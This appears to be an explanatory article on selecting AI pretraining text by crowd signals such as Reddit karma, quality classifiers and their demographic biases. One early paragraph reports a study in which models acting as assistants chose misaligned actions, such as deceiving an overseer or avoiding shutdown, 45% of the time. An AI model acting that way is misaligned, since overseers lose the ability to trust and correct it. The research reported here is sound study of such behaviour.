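# Using popularity, engagement and citation signals in place of a curator's judgment when selecting text for AI training

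## What does it mean to let a crowd choose training text?

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from the words before it. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and later adjusts it with smaller, more specialised collections. Much of the pretraining corpus usually comes from the public web. Nobody can read that much, so developers rely on automatic rules to decide which documents to keep. Some of these rules use crowd signals, which are numbers produced by what many people have already done with a document, such as voting for it, sharing it, linking to it, citing it or buying it. The alternative is a curator, a person or team who decides, text by text or by written criteria, what goes into the corpus.

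### What selection does to a model

The curation of pretraining data decides what a model learns from (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*). Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public web archive that holds around 250 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*). DCLM-Baseline, an open research corpus, keeps about 1% of its Common Crawl source (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*), which still leaves 3.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

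Some evidence suggests that models learn dispositions as well as facts from their training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the material about AI systems. They then had each model, in the role of an AI assistant, choose between two actions, one of which AI safety researchers would call misaligned, such as deceiving an overseer or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced this to 9%. A clear gap remained after both models had gone through identical later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) likewise reports that document-style text is especially effective at producing robustly aligned behaviour.

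Tice and colleagues generated their documents to match many of the test questions, so their main result is better evidence about inserting text than about choosing among texts that people wrote. In a comparison closer to selection, they removed most discussion of AI from one model's corpus and replaced it with more of the remaining text. That model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, so omission alone changed the figure by 14 points.

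Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open model families and compared the documents' stances with the models' stances on eight policy issues, including migration and social welfare. The average correlation was 0.88. The team calls this an association, since nobody altered the data to see whether the models' stances would change. They also found that corpora with different filters leaned the same way on all eight issues and differed mainly in how strongly. The usual web filters may therefore affect a model's politics less than the web itself does. However, a collection of hand-picked exemplary texts is much narrower and could differ from the web much more.

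Developers might also stop filtering altogether. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample produced the best results once the models were large enough and had trained for long enough. But they measured only prediction error and performance on standard benchmarks, not which values a model picks up from an unfiltered crawl.

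### The worry about hidden authorship

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn from the best human writing, meaning essays, letters, speeches and stories in which people reason well and treat one another decently. Somebody has to choose which ones. If a curator includes a dozen essays against eating meat but leaves out a thoughtful cattle farmer's memoir, the model will be trained on one view of animals far more often than the other, even though the curator wrote nothing about animals. The curator has influenced the model as an author would, but the influence is harder to notice because every document was written by someone else.

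Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, uses "curation" for any decision about what a dataset should include, whether the criterion is what someone says, how they say it or who is speaking. She writes that these decisions are "choices about designing a world", including the values it should contain, and that neither linguistics nor social science has a ready set of answers. She accepts this as an objection to imposing one set of values on everyone, but not to curation itself, because she thinks curation is unavoidable. A developer who takes whatever text is easiest to get has also made a choice, and the resulting dataset still reflects the language and values of a particular group. She recommends documenting the data so that users can find out whose text a model learned from.

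A curator who selects for quality also makes a judgment about values. Albalak and colleagues point out that "high-quality" has no settled meaning for pretraining text. They use it to mean text that humans wrote and that has probably been edited, and they warn that quality filters imply a judgment about which values are preferred. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, argue that nobody can build a corpus without adopting some view of whose language is worth having. *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (2023) extends the concern to datasets with human labels, where the curator often writes the labellers' guidelines too.

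Some developers openly choose texts for their values. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes a corpus meant to give models a concern for the welfare of humans, the biosphere and AI systems. The developers retrieved scientific papers, had one model rewrite them as prose relevant to decisions, and had another check each case for relevance and "polarity" (roughly, which way it points). Of the 2,653 cases that passed the check, 934 became training documents. This goes beyond selection because it changes the wording, but the developers state their aim and each document records its source paper.

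A cruder example shows why people might distrust a curator's good intentions. *Curation is All You Need* (2025), a self-published post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports training on the output of more than 200 hand-picked people and some 8,000 social media users selected by an algorithm. The standard for inclusion was the writer's own view of what benefits humanity. The writer also calls fasting a miracle and questions whether an AI that describes vaccines as safe and effective can count as safe. These views are medically unreliable, and a model that learns from people who share them may well repeat them. Most curators have more conventional opinions, but their opinions can enter the corpus in the same way.

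### The proposed escape

A developer can let a crowd choose the training text instead of a curator. Thousands or millions of strangers have already sorted the material for their own reasons, mostly without thinking about AI training, and the developer uses the result. If someone complains that the corpus holds too many essays of one persuasion, the developer can answer that readers put them there. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, used a rule of this kind to build WebText, the corpus behind OpenAI's GPT-2, although the reasons they gave were document quality and the expense of manual filtering, not neutrality.

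The signals fall into four families:

- Votes are judgments that readers register by pressing a button for or against a post; karma, the score on the discussion site Reddit, is roughly upvotes minus downvotes.
- Engagement covers recorded reactions such as clicks, likes, replies and shares, whether or not they express approval, so that an angry reply adds as much to the count as a grateful one.
- Links and citations come from other writers, who point to a text from a Wikipedia article, for example, or from the reference list of a scientific paper.
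- Sales record that people bought a book, and bestseller lists turn those purchases into a rank.

Whatever the signal, the procedure has much the same shape. Albalak and colleagues divide every method of data selection into a utility function, which assigns each document a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns the number into a decision. In most filters a program computes the number from the text itself, for instance from its length or its share of alphabetic characters. With a crowd signal the number comes from people's behaviour towards the text. The steps are as follows:

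1. The developer assembles a candidate pool P, such as every page to which the users of some site have linked.
2. For each document d in the pool, the developer looks up the signal S(d), which might be a karma score or a citation count.
3. The developer fixes a threshold t and keeps d if S(d) ≥ t. A rule of this form is a threshold filter.
4. The developer removes a set of exclusions X, such as duplicates, pages in other languages or pages with obscene words.
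5. The remaining documents form the corpus, C = {d ∈ P : S(d) ≥ t and d ∉ X}.

If five essays have scores of 1, 2, 4, 40 and 900, a threshold of 3 keeps three of them and a threshold of 100 keeps one. A threshold filter checks only whether a score is high enough, so with a threshold of 3 it treats the essay with 4 points the same as the essay with 900.

Some developers add chance to step 3, so that high-scoring documents usually get in and low-scoring ones occasionally do. Others repeat the high scorers several times in the training data. In a more consequential variation, the developer uses texts that a crowd has approved as a reference set, trains a quality classifier (a small model that recognises text resembling the set), and runs it over the rest of the web. S(d) is then an estimate of how closely d resembles what the crowd liked, so the crowd's taste can determine whether a document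 is selected even if nobody in the crowd has seen it. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) counts selection by trained models, including such classifiers, as one of the two main families of methods for judging individual documents, alongside fixed rules.

### What the developer still decides

Four decisions in the procedure stay with the developer. The choice of platform determines whose actions count. A forum for programmers and a forum for new parents will both produce scores, and the scores will reward different things. The choice of signal matters because the same post can have a high score and few replies, or a middling score and a thousand furious ones. (The developer must also choose when to read the signal, since citations and sales accumulate for years.)

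The third decision is where to set the threshold, and the signal itself rarely provides a basis for choosing. Developers face a similar choice with language filters, which score each page on how likely it is to be in English. Albalak and colleagues report that the makers of three well-known corpora set the minimum probability at 0.99, 0.65 and 0.5. The tools differed somewhat, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they also note that the threshold depends in part on how much data the developer wants. That can influence a karma threshold too.

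Exclusions are the last of the four, and they can override the crowd's choices. Radford and colleagues removed every Wikipedia page from WebText, however many Reddit users had approved of it, because Wikipedia text could overlap with their test data. Another corpus, C4, excludes any page containing a word from a public list of obscenities. According to Albalak and colleagues, later corpus builders objected that such lists also remove legal and medical pages.

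### Three meanings of "neutral"

Someone who calls a crowd-selected corpus neutral may have any of three properties in mind.

Item neutrality means that the curator's opinion of a particular text does not affect whether that text is included. The test is whether a curator with opposite opinions, applying the same rule, would end up with the same documents. A threshold filter passes as long as the developer chose the platform, signal, threshold and exclusions without particular texts in mind.

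Outcome neutrality means that the selection favours no side in a contested question of value. To test for it, one examines the corpus, having first decided what the sides are and what would count as favouring one, perhaps unequal numbers or a departure from the proportions in the candidate pool. Ceron and colleagues think full political neutrality is impossible in a language model, since giving every opinion equal room would mean giving it to defences of Nazism too.

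Representative neutrality means that the people whose choices produce the signal reflect the people the result affects. Checking for it requires examining the crowd, but someone must first decide who is affected. That could be the model's users or, more broadly, everyone it gives advice about.

Suppose an online forum for city cyclists has 200 essays on whether drivers should pay to enter the city centre, 100 in favour and 100 against. Four in five members support the charge, and members vote for essays they agree with and against the rest. An essay with 50 readers will then score about +30 if it supports the charge (40 votes up, 10 down) and about −30 if it opposes it. A developer who keeps every essay with a score of at least 3 will get nearly all of the essays in favour and almost none of those against. The developer would keep the same essays whatever their own view of the charge, so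 the selection has item neutrality. It lacks outcome neutrality because an evenly split pool produced a corpus that almost entirely supports the charge. It also lacks representative neutrality because only cyclists voted, and the model will also answer questions from drivers, shopkeepers and bus passengers.

Outcome neutrality and representative neutrality can also each occur without the other. If the forum's members were a perfect cross-section of the city, and the city favoured the charge by four to one, the same rule would produce the same lopsided corpus. A forum of cyclists who split evenly on the charge would favour neither side, however poorly they represented everyone else.

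## How has Reddit karma selected training text, and what standard did it pass on?

WebText, which OpenAI built in 2019 to train GPT-2, is the best-known corpus that a crowd helped choose. Other developers soon repeated the method. OpenAI later used WebText to help train a quality classifier for GPT-3.

### How OpenAI built WebText

Radford and colleagues first experimented with Common Crawl but found, as an earlier team had, that many of the documents were unintelligible. The earlier team had got its best results by keeping only the documents most similar to its test questions. Radford and colleagues did not want to assume which tasks their model would perform, so they used pages that Reddit's users had already sorted.

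The procedure went as follows:

1. The team collected outbound links, meaning links in Reddit posts that lead to pages elsewhere on the web.
2. They kept each link that had received at least 3 karma, which gave them 45 million links.
3. They extracted the text of the pages with two programs that separate an article from the surrounding web code.
4. They left out links created after December 2017, removed duplicates and non-English pages, and applied some further cleaning rules that they did not spell out.
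5. They removed every Wikipedia page.
6. Slightly over 8 million documents remained, amounting to 40 GB of text.

Fewer than one link in five became a document. The team gives no breakdown of the losses, but some links presumably led to pictures or videos, several links can point to the same page, and the 45 million may include links from after the cut-off date. The language rule was thorough. A detector later found only about 10 MB of French in the corpus, so a French essay with thousands of points was less likely to be included than an English one with 3.

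A score of 3 is a low bar, since a handful of people could get a page into the corpus. By most accounts, a new Reddit post starts with one point for its submitter's own vote. Radford and colleagues do not mention this starting point, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's scores included it. If they did, a link needed a net two votes from other people; if not, it needed three. Voters were also judging a Reddit post, usually a headline and a link, while the model learned from the linked page.

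Radford and colleagues treat karma only as a rough indicator that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". A page can be any of these without being true or fair.

### What came through the rule

OpenAI did not release WebText, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen rebuilt it as an open corpus called OpenWebText. After they removed near-duplicates and documents shorter than 128 tokens, it contained 8,013,769 documents and was 40 GB, the same size as WebText. A later project, OpenWebText2, kept the minimum Reddit score of 3 but added more recent links and other languages. Its documentation praises Reddit for providing "decentralized curation by design", which is much closer to the idea of a crowd replacing a curator than anything in OpenAI's account.

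Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the 311,000 web domains in OpenWebText supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* each contributed about 115,000 documents, followed by the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and Reuters. Blogging platforms, sports sites and technology news sites were also common.

Gururangan and colleagues say that mainstream news makes up the overwhelming majority of OpenWebText. The ten largest sources they list don't establish this, because they account for only about a tenth of the documents. But the list does show that a very large crowd, free to link to anything, repeatedly chose the same professional publishers. A developer hoping Reddit would turn up good writing by unknown people would have found some in the corpus, along with a great deal of text that any newspaper reader could have picked.

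These counts cannot show how much the votes contributed to this result. Reddit users may simply post many links to the BBC, in which case news dominated the candidate pool before anyone voted. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare the links that reached 3 points with those that fell short, which Gururangan and colleagues did not do. OpenWebText2's developers planned to release all the pages they had scraped, along with data about the Reddit posts, so the comparison should be possible.

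The people who posted and voted on Reddit were also unrepresentative of the public. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2016 survey figures showing that 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% called themselves liberal against 19% conservative. WebText has item neutrality because nobody at OpenAI judged particular pages, but judging by these figures, it lacks representative neutrality for almost any population that might use the model.

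### From votes to resemblance

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), drew on Reddit votes in two ways. The first was the direct use of an expanded version of WebText, which supplied 19 billion tokens, less than 4% of the text OpenAI had assembled. OpenAI still gave it 22% of the training mix, because the team sampled more often from datasets it considered better. During training, the model went through the expanded WebText almost three times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

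The second way could select pages that nobody had voted on. OpenAI trained a quality classifier to distinguish reference texts, drawn from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books, from raw Common Crawl. The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights for a document and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A document scores close to 1 if its vocabulary resembles that of the reference texts and close to 0 if it resembles that of an ordinary page from the crawl. Filtering with this classifier and removing duplicates cut Common Crawl from 45 TB to 570 GB.

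OpenAI did not use a fixed threshold, because it wanted to keep a few documents unlike the reference texts. For each document with score s, a program drew a random number x and kept the document if x was greater than 1 − s. The random numbers followed a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. In the version that OpenAI used, the probability that x exceeds some value y is (1 + y)^−α, where a higher α makes the filter stricter. Putting 1 − s in place of y gives the chance that a document survives:

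P(keep) = (2 − s)^−α

OpenAI set α to 9. A page with a score of 0.9 then has a 1.1^−9 chance of being kept, or about 42%. At a score of 0.5 the chance is 1.5^−9, about one in 38, and at a score of 0 it is one in 512. Reddit users had some influence even on this setting, because OpenAI chose α by looking at the scores its classifier gave to WebText.

The developers of *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus of about 800 GB, adopted the same rule with two changes. They used only OpenWebText2 as the reference set, which makes their classifier a purer case of karma at second hand than OpenAI's. They also set α to 3, because that left them with the amount of text they needed. The difference matters most for low-scoring pages:

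| Classifier score | Chance of being kept, α = 9 | Chance of being kept, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

On the Common Crawl text that the Pile's developers tested, α = 3 kept 24% and α = 9 would have kept 6%. *AboutMe* (2024), which examines how filters treat the pages of different web authors, notes that regression classifiers tend to give most Common Crawl pages low scores. The choice of α therefore affects whether most of the web is kept, and the Pile's developers based theirs on the size of the corpus.

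Much of the crowd's judgment is lost when a classifier replaces the karma rule. The classifier is trained to distinguish pages that passed the rule from ordinary web pages. OpenAI did not use links that Reddit users had downvoted as negative examples, so the classifier could not learn which of the posted links voters preferred. It could learn only how the sort of page that gets linked on Reddit differs from the web at large. Suppose Reddit users upvote one article about an election and downvote another about the same election because it is dishonest. If both use the vocabulary of news reporting, both will get high scores from the classifier.

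Choosing text that more closely resembles the reference set does not always help the model, either. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested the rule at six values of α from 1 to 8, using a classifier with OpenWebText2 as its reference set. The study trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 GB of text from each setting. Gururangan and colleagues cite the result as evidence that aggressive filtering makes models worse at later tasks.

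### Whose writing the filter preferred

To find out whose language this kind of filter favours, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's classifier from its published description. They trained it with 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and Books3 (a large collection of copyrighted e-books) as positive examples and 240 million words of Common Crawl as negative ones. It classified about 92% of held-out documents correctly.

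They applied it to 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools, published between 2010 and 2019. These papers cover similar topics everywhere, and public records describe the area around each school, so the team could compare scores across places without knowing anything about individual writers.

The team first looked at the subject and style of 10,000 opinion pieces. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher, on average, than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. A student's short first-person piece about the canteen was therefore at a disadvantage however well it was written.

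The team then averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and ran a regression, a method that estimates how each factor goes with the score when the others stay fixed. They found the following:

- A school in an entirely rural county scores 6.9 points lower than one in an entirely urban county.
- An increase of 17 percentage points in the share of local adults with a college degree goes with a rise of 1 point.
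- A doubling of local home values also goes with a rise of 1 point, as does a fourfold increase in the number of students.
- Public schools score 1.5 points higher than private ones.

Each effect is small, but together they are substantial. The regression predicts a gap of about 12 points between two schools of the same size and type if one is in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $800,000, and the other is in a wholly rural county where the figures are 20% and $100,000. Location accounts for 6.9 points of the gap, home values for 3 and education for 2.4. A filter that discards most low-scoring pages could turn a gap of that size into a large difference in how much text each community contributes.

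All the factors together explain 14% of the variation between schools (R² = 0.14), so a school's location predicts its score poorly. Some of the effects also depend on what else the regression includes. When Gururangan and colleagues added each school's racial make-up, home values no longer had a significant effect. When they added the local Republican vote share in 2016, it was strongly and negatively associated with the score, and neither home values nor rural location remained significant. Rural counties tend to vote Republican, so the effects of rural location and vote share are hard to separate. The team preferred the version without vote share because they found wealth and geography a more plausible influence on student writing than parents' politics.

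The regression across schools also includes no measure of topic, even though the earlier analysis found that topic matters a great deal. Urban papers might score higher because their students write more about national politics, or because they write more formally about the same things. A developer would want to know which, since adding more rural reporting on elections would address only the first cause. The sample covers only schools that used one particular website template and kept an online archive.

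Gururangan and colleagues also checked the filter against three other standards of quality, including the factual reliability of news sources. They used it to score 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference (p = 0.085). A test with almost 18,000 articles should have detected even a modest preference for accurate sources, so any preference the filter has is very weak. This fits what the classifier measures, since an unreliable outlet can write in the same register as a reliable one.

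The next standard was the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. Across 12,100 essays, the filter's scores correlated at 0.12 with the examiners' grades, so the grades account for between 1% and 2% of the variation in the scores. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 67 points higher than essays on the baseline question. Essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience, scored slightly below the baseline.

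Finally, the team scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower than fan fiction. This is perhaps the most awkward finding for someone who wants a model to learn from exemplary human writing. The filter would discard much of the poetry and drama that expert readers had singled out, because it does not look like news reports or encyclopaedia articles.

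The filter, built partly on votes, favoured writing from educated, urban places, but how much of that effect came from karma is unknown. Only a third of the positive examples were pages that Reddit users had linked to. The other two thirds came from Wikipedia and books, and the team did not train a separate classifier on each source. The low scores for verse might reflect its scarcity in all three sources. The preference for writing about politics and sport would fit a corpus full of news, but it would fit Wikipedia too. Running a classifier like the one behind *The Pile* on the same school newspapers, with OpenWebText2 as its only reference set, could help isolate the effect of karma.

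### Votes for a good explanation

The most influential recent use of Reddit votes is quite different from WebText's. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a competition in which participants filter the same pool of Common Crawl text and train models by a fixed recipe, so that differences in the results come from the data. Its organisers also built their own entry, DCLM-Baseline, using fastText, a quality classifier small enough to score billions of pages.

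The organisers trained the classifier on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples. Half of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses. The rest came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where users ask for and give simple explanations. The organisers paired each question with its highest-scoring answer, or the longer one if two tied. A pair qualified if the question had a score of at least 0 and at least three comments, and the answer had a score of at least 5. The negative examples were a random sample of web pages. The organisers then used the classifier to score the whole pool and kept the top 10%.

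Votes make finer distinctions here than they did in WebText. A WebText link needed only a low score, while an ELI5 answer had to outscore the other answers to the same question. The voters are also a narrower group, drawn from one forum that the organisers chose, with their own idea of what a good answer looks like. But the classifier loses much of this detail, for the same reason GPT-3's did. Its negative examples don't include the answers that voters passed over, so it learns to recognise an ELI5 explanation but not what made the winning one better.

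The organisers compared several reference sets, training models of 7 billion parameters on the text that each one selected. They scored the models on 22 benchmark tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect result:

| Reference texts for the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books (similar to GPT-3's) | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
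| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

The set that depends most directly on the old three-point rule came last. In another comparison with the same training settings, a model trained on data without classifier filtering scored 38.3, which suggests that filtering for resemblance to OpenWebText2 lowered performance on these tasks. The organisers say they could not properly explore how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences deserve some caution.

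The comparison does not show that Reddit's voters produced the winning score, because it tests ELI5 only in combination with OpenHermes, which contains no votes. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the combined set as mostly instructions, questions and answers, rather than the prose of encyclopaedias and books. Many of the benchmark tasks are also questions with answers. The classifier may have done well because it found pages in a useful format, and ELI5 answers picked at random might have worked nearly as well.

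The organisers also tested whether human judgment would have done better. They asked 16 AI students and professors to mark 499 documents as good or bad for training a language model. Three people judged each document, and the judges agreed 71% of the time. The organisers found no clear relationship between how closely a filter agreed with the judges and how good a model it produced. Asking a language model whether a document was suitable matched the human verdicts more closely than the fastText classifiers did, but produced a weaker model. The organisers suggest that human curators may choose too narrow a range of text.

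This counts against curators, but only to a limited extent. The judges were poor at guessing which documents would raise a model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They weren't asked to find writing in which people reason well or treat one another decently, and the benchmarks would not have detected the difference if they had been. For the same reason, the ELI5 classifier's success is weak evidence that its choices are good examples of anything beyond clear explanation.

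Selecting by PageRank, which measures a site's popularity by how central it is in the web's network of links, did not help either. The organisers divided the pool into fifths by PageRank and trained models on each, but none did better than models trained on a random sample of the whole pool.

### Where votes survive in current pipelines

Reddit votes still enter open training corpora in 2025 and 2026, mostly through the ELI5 half of this classifier's training data. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, published in September 2026, describes the classifier as scaling well and performing strongly. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compares four classifiers for its last filtering stage, including one trained on OpenHermes and ELI5.

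Developers who reuse the classifier rely on Reddit users' votes, whether or not they think about Reddit. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) repeats the DataComp-LM set-up and reports several unexpected patterns among the documents that the classifier ranked highest and lowest. It also notes that the choice of reference texts limits how good such a filter can be.

*MiniCPM4* (2025) describes language models designed to run on users' own devices. Its developers tried many candidate reference texts and kept those that improved a model in tests. The final set includes ELI5, OpenHermes, real educational materials, textbook-style passages written by a language model, curated web pages, and documents that a language model had scored above 4. They say developers now choose such examples mainly by model scoring or by hand. In this pipeline, a high karma score is no longer enough reason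 to use a text, because the text must also improve test results.

Model scoring has become the main alternative to votes. Developers write a scoring rubric and have a large language model apply it to a sample of documents. They then train a smaller classifier to reproduce the scores and run it over the whole crawl. FineWeb-Edu, an open English corpus, made this approach popular with a classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings of educational value. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) uses the same method. Its developers first tried the FineWeb-Edu classifier, but it had learned only from English text and did not transfer well, so they trained their own on GPT-4o's ratings of the educational content of Portuguese pages, from 0 to 5.

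*Gaperon* (2025), which covers English and French, trains a small classifier on a language model's labels of low, medium and high quality. Of about 2,500 test documents labelled "high", the classifier identified 77% correctly and rated nearly all the others as medium. The developers used its scores to discard documents and to decide how often the rest would appear in training. For Arabic, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) combines a copy of the FineWeb-Edu approach with a fastText classifier trained partly on Wikipedia articles. It checks the fastText classifier against examples labelled by people.

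None of these three projects relies on Reddit votes to judge text outside English, probably because most of Reddit is in English and a developer working in Arabic or Portuguese has no equivalent of ELI5 at the same scale. A language model can apply a rubric in any language it handles well. The developer also states what counts as quality, which brings back a curator's written criteria, although a model now applies them.

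Some developers combine the two approaches. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, note that the filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline each remove about 90% of the data, which leaves too little for very long training runs. To keep more text, they use several classifiers and have a model rephrase some of it. When a document can be included because of any one of several scores, or after a model has reworded it, it is hard to say whose approval put it there.

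A third replacement selects text by its similarity to benchmark questions instead of by votes or rubrics. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by this similarity, trains a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10%, and applies it to the full pool. The benchmarks become the standard of good text. Radford and colleagues rejected a smaller version of this approach in 2019, choosing karma because they didn't want to assume what their model would be used for.

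All of these projects are open and publish how they select their text. *DataComp-LM* lists Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral among the models whose training datasets are closed, and for models like these, outsiders cannot tell whether Reddit votes influenced which text was selected.

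## What does an upvote measure?

Any logged-in Reddit user can vote a post or comment up or down. Radford and colleagues treated the score as only a rough indicator of a page's appeal. Research gives a better idea of what the score means by examining who uses Reddit, what people do before they vote, and how much of a score comes from luck.

### Who votes

Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans' Social Media Use 2025*, estimate that 26% of American adults use Reddit, up from 18% in 2021, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,022 adults. The size of the rise is uncertain because Pew switched from telephone interviews to a mixture of web, mail and phone between those years. About four in ten adults with a college degree use the site, compared with 28% of those with some college education and 15% of those with a high school diploma or less. Men, people under 30 and Democrats are also more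 likely to use it than other adults.

Pew also asked who regularly gets news on each site. These people may be closer to the crowd that votes on links to articles. The figures below are for August 2025 and come from Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025):

| Share of the site's regular news users | Reddit | X | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
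| Men | 67% | 67% | 40% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 39% | 35% | 21% |
| Aged 65 or over | 2% | 9% | 16% |
| College degree | 41% | 36% | 26% |
| Democrats, or leaning Democratic | 63% | 42% | 46% |
| Republicans, or leaning Republican | 34% | 56% | 50% |

Reddit and X have the same share of men but lean in opposite political directions. A developer who took popular political essays from one site instead of the other would be relying on the judgment of a different group of people, even with the same popularity threshold. The developer would learn little from either site about what older people value, and Reddit has almost no older users.

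The group of Reddit users behind WebText was smaller and younger. Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* found that 4% of American adults used Reddit in 2016. Gururangan and colleagues cite Pew's shares of men (71%) and under-30s (59%) for all Reddit users, but in the report these figures cover only those who got news there. Of these news users, 47% called themselves liberal and 13% conservative. Pew asked about ideology in 2016 and party in 2025, so the two surveys cannot show whether Reddit's politics have changed.

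These surveys cover only the United States, so they leave out Reddit voters in other countries. Their figures also describe everyone who uses the site or reads news there, including many people who rarely vote.

### Voting without opening the page

A score does not show whether the voters read anything. To find out, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (*Consumers and Curators*, 2017) recruited 309 registered Reddit users through posts on the site's forums. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their clicks, page loads and votes on Reddit from August 2015 to July 2016. About half voted in fewer than 1% of their recorded interactions.

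Participants voted on 41,540 posts, 30,421 of them (73%) without first opening the content or the comments. Of the participants who voted, 31% opened the content or comments before fewer than a fifth of their votes, while about 17% did so before at least four fifths. Frequent voters were no more likely than occasional ones to vote without opening either.

The participants were volunteers, and Glenski and colleagues warn that they may not represent Reddit's users, so they drew conclusions only about how people vote, not what they like. The 73% also pools everyone's votes, so a few very active people could have influenced it heavily. And someone who voted without opening a post may still have read the article elsewhere or understood a picture from its thumbnail. Even with generous allowances for these problems, a large share of votes on posts must have been reactions to a headline.

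This matters most for corpora like WebText, whose developers used votes on a post to decide whether to include the linked page. The study year also falls within the period when Reddit users were posting WebText's links. Suppose a careful essay has a dull title and a sloppy one has a title that readers enjoy agreeing with. If three quarters of voters look only at the titles, the sloppy essay may well get the higher score, and a model will learn from text that most of the essay's upvoters never read.

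The ELI5 answers behind the DataComp-LM classifier, by contrast, are comments. A comment's text usually appears next to its voting buttons, so people who voted on an answer had probably read at least some of it. Participants in the study also cast more than four times as many votes on comments as on posts. A developer who wants karma to reflect a reaction to the text itself has better reason to use comments than links.

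### Position and early votes

Most people see Reddit's posts as a ranked list, which participants in the browsing study re-sorted in only 3% of page loads. They were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth, and their interest dropped sharply between the 25th and 26th posts, where the first page ended. This is position bias, the tendency for items near the top to get more attention whatever their merit.

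On Reddit, votes also help to determine position. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the formula that Reddit used in 2014 to order posts within a forum:

hot score = log(u − d) − age / 750

Here u is the number of upvotes, d is the number of downvotes and age is the time since submission in minutes. Reddit's published code used a base-10 logarithm, so going from 1 net vote to 10 lifted a post as much as going from 10 to 100. Early votes therefore affected a post's position far more than later ones. The second term steadily pushed posts down as they aged, so a post 750 minutes (12.5 hours) old needed ten times as many net votes as a new one to rank equally.

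Votes move a post up the list, where more people see it and some of them vote for it, which moves it up further. Two equally appealing posts can end up far apart on the list because only one got a few votes in its first half hour.

Stoddard measured how an article's starting page affected its upvotes on Hacker News, a forum for programmers that works much like Reddit but doesn't let people downvote stories. Its main ranking shows 30 articles per page. He selected articles that entered this ranking within 30 minutes of submission and with exactly 3 upvotes. Voters had treated these articles alike up to that point, so the page each one started on depended on what else was in the ranking at the time. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

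How much this kind of luck matters depends on the threshold. Every article in the comparison already had 3 upvotes, so a threshold of 3 would keep them all. A threshold of 30 would keep more than half of those that started on the first page and drop most of the others. Some of the difference between a score of 35 and a score of 5 comes from chance timing, so a developer who raises the threshold to get better text would be selecting partly for luck.

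Early votes can also influence later voters directly, because voters can see the current score. This influence of visible earlier choices on later ones is called herding. It is hard to detect by observation, since a comment that people liked early on may just be a good comment. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) avoided this problem by running an experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither.

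An artificial upvote from the researchers made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it. This is a relative increase, so if 50 in every 1,000 viewers would have upvoted the comment anyway, about 66 would after the artificial upvote. The effect accumulated, and the artificially upvoted comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average.

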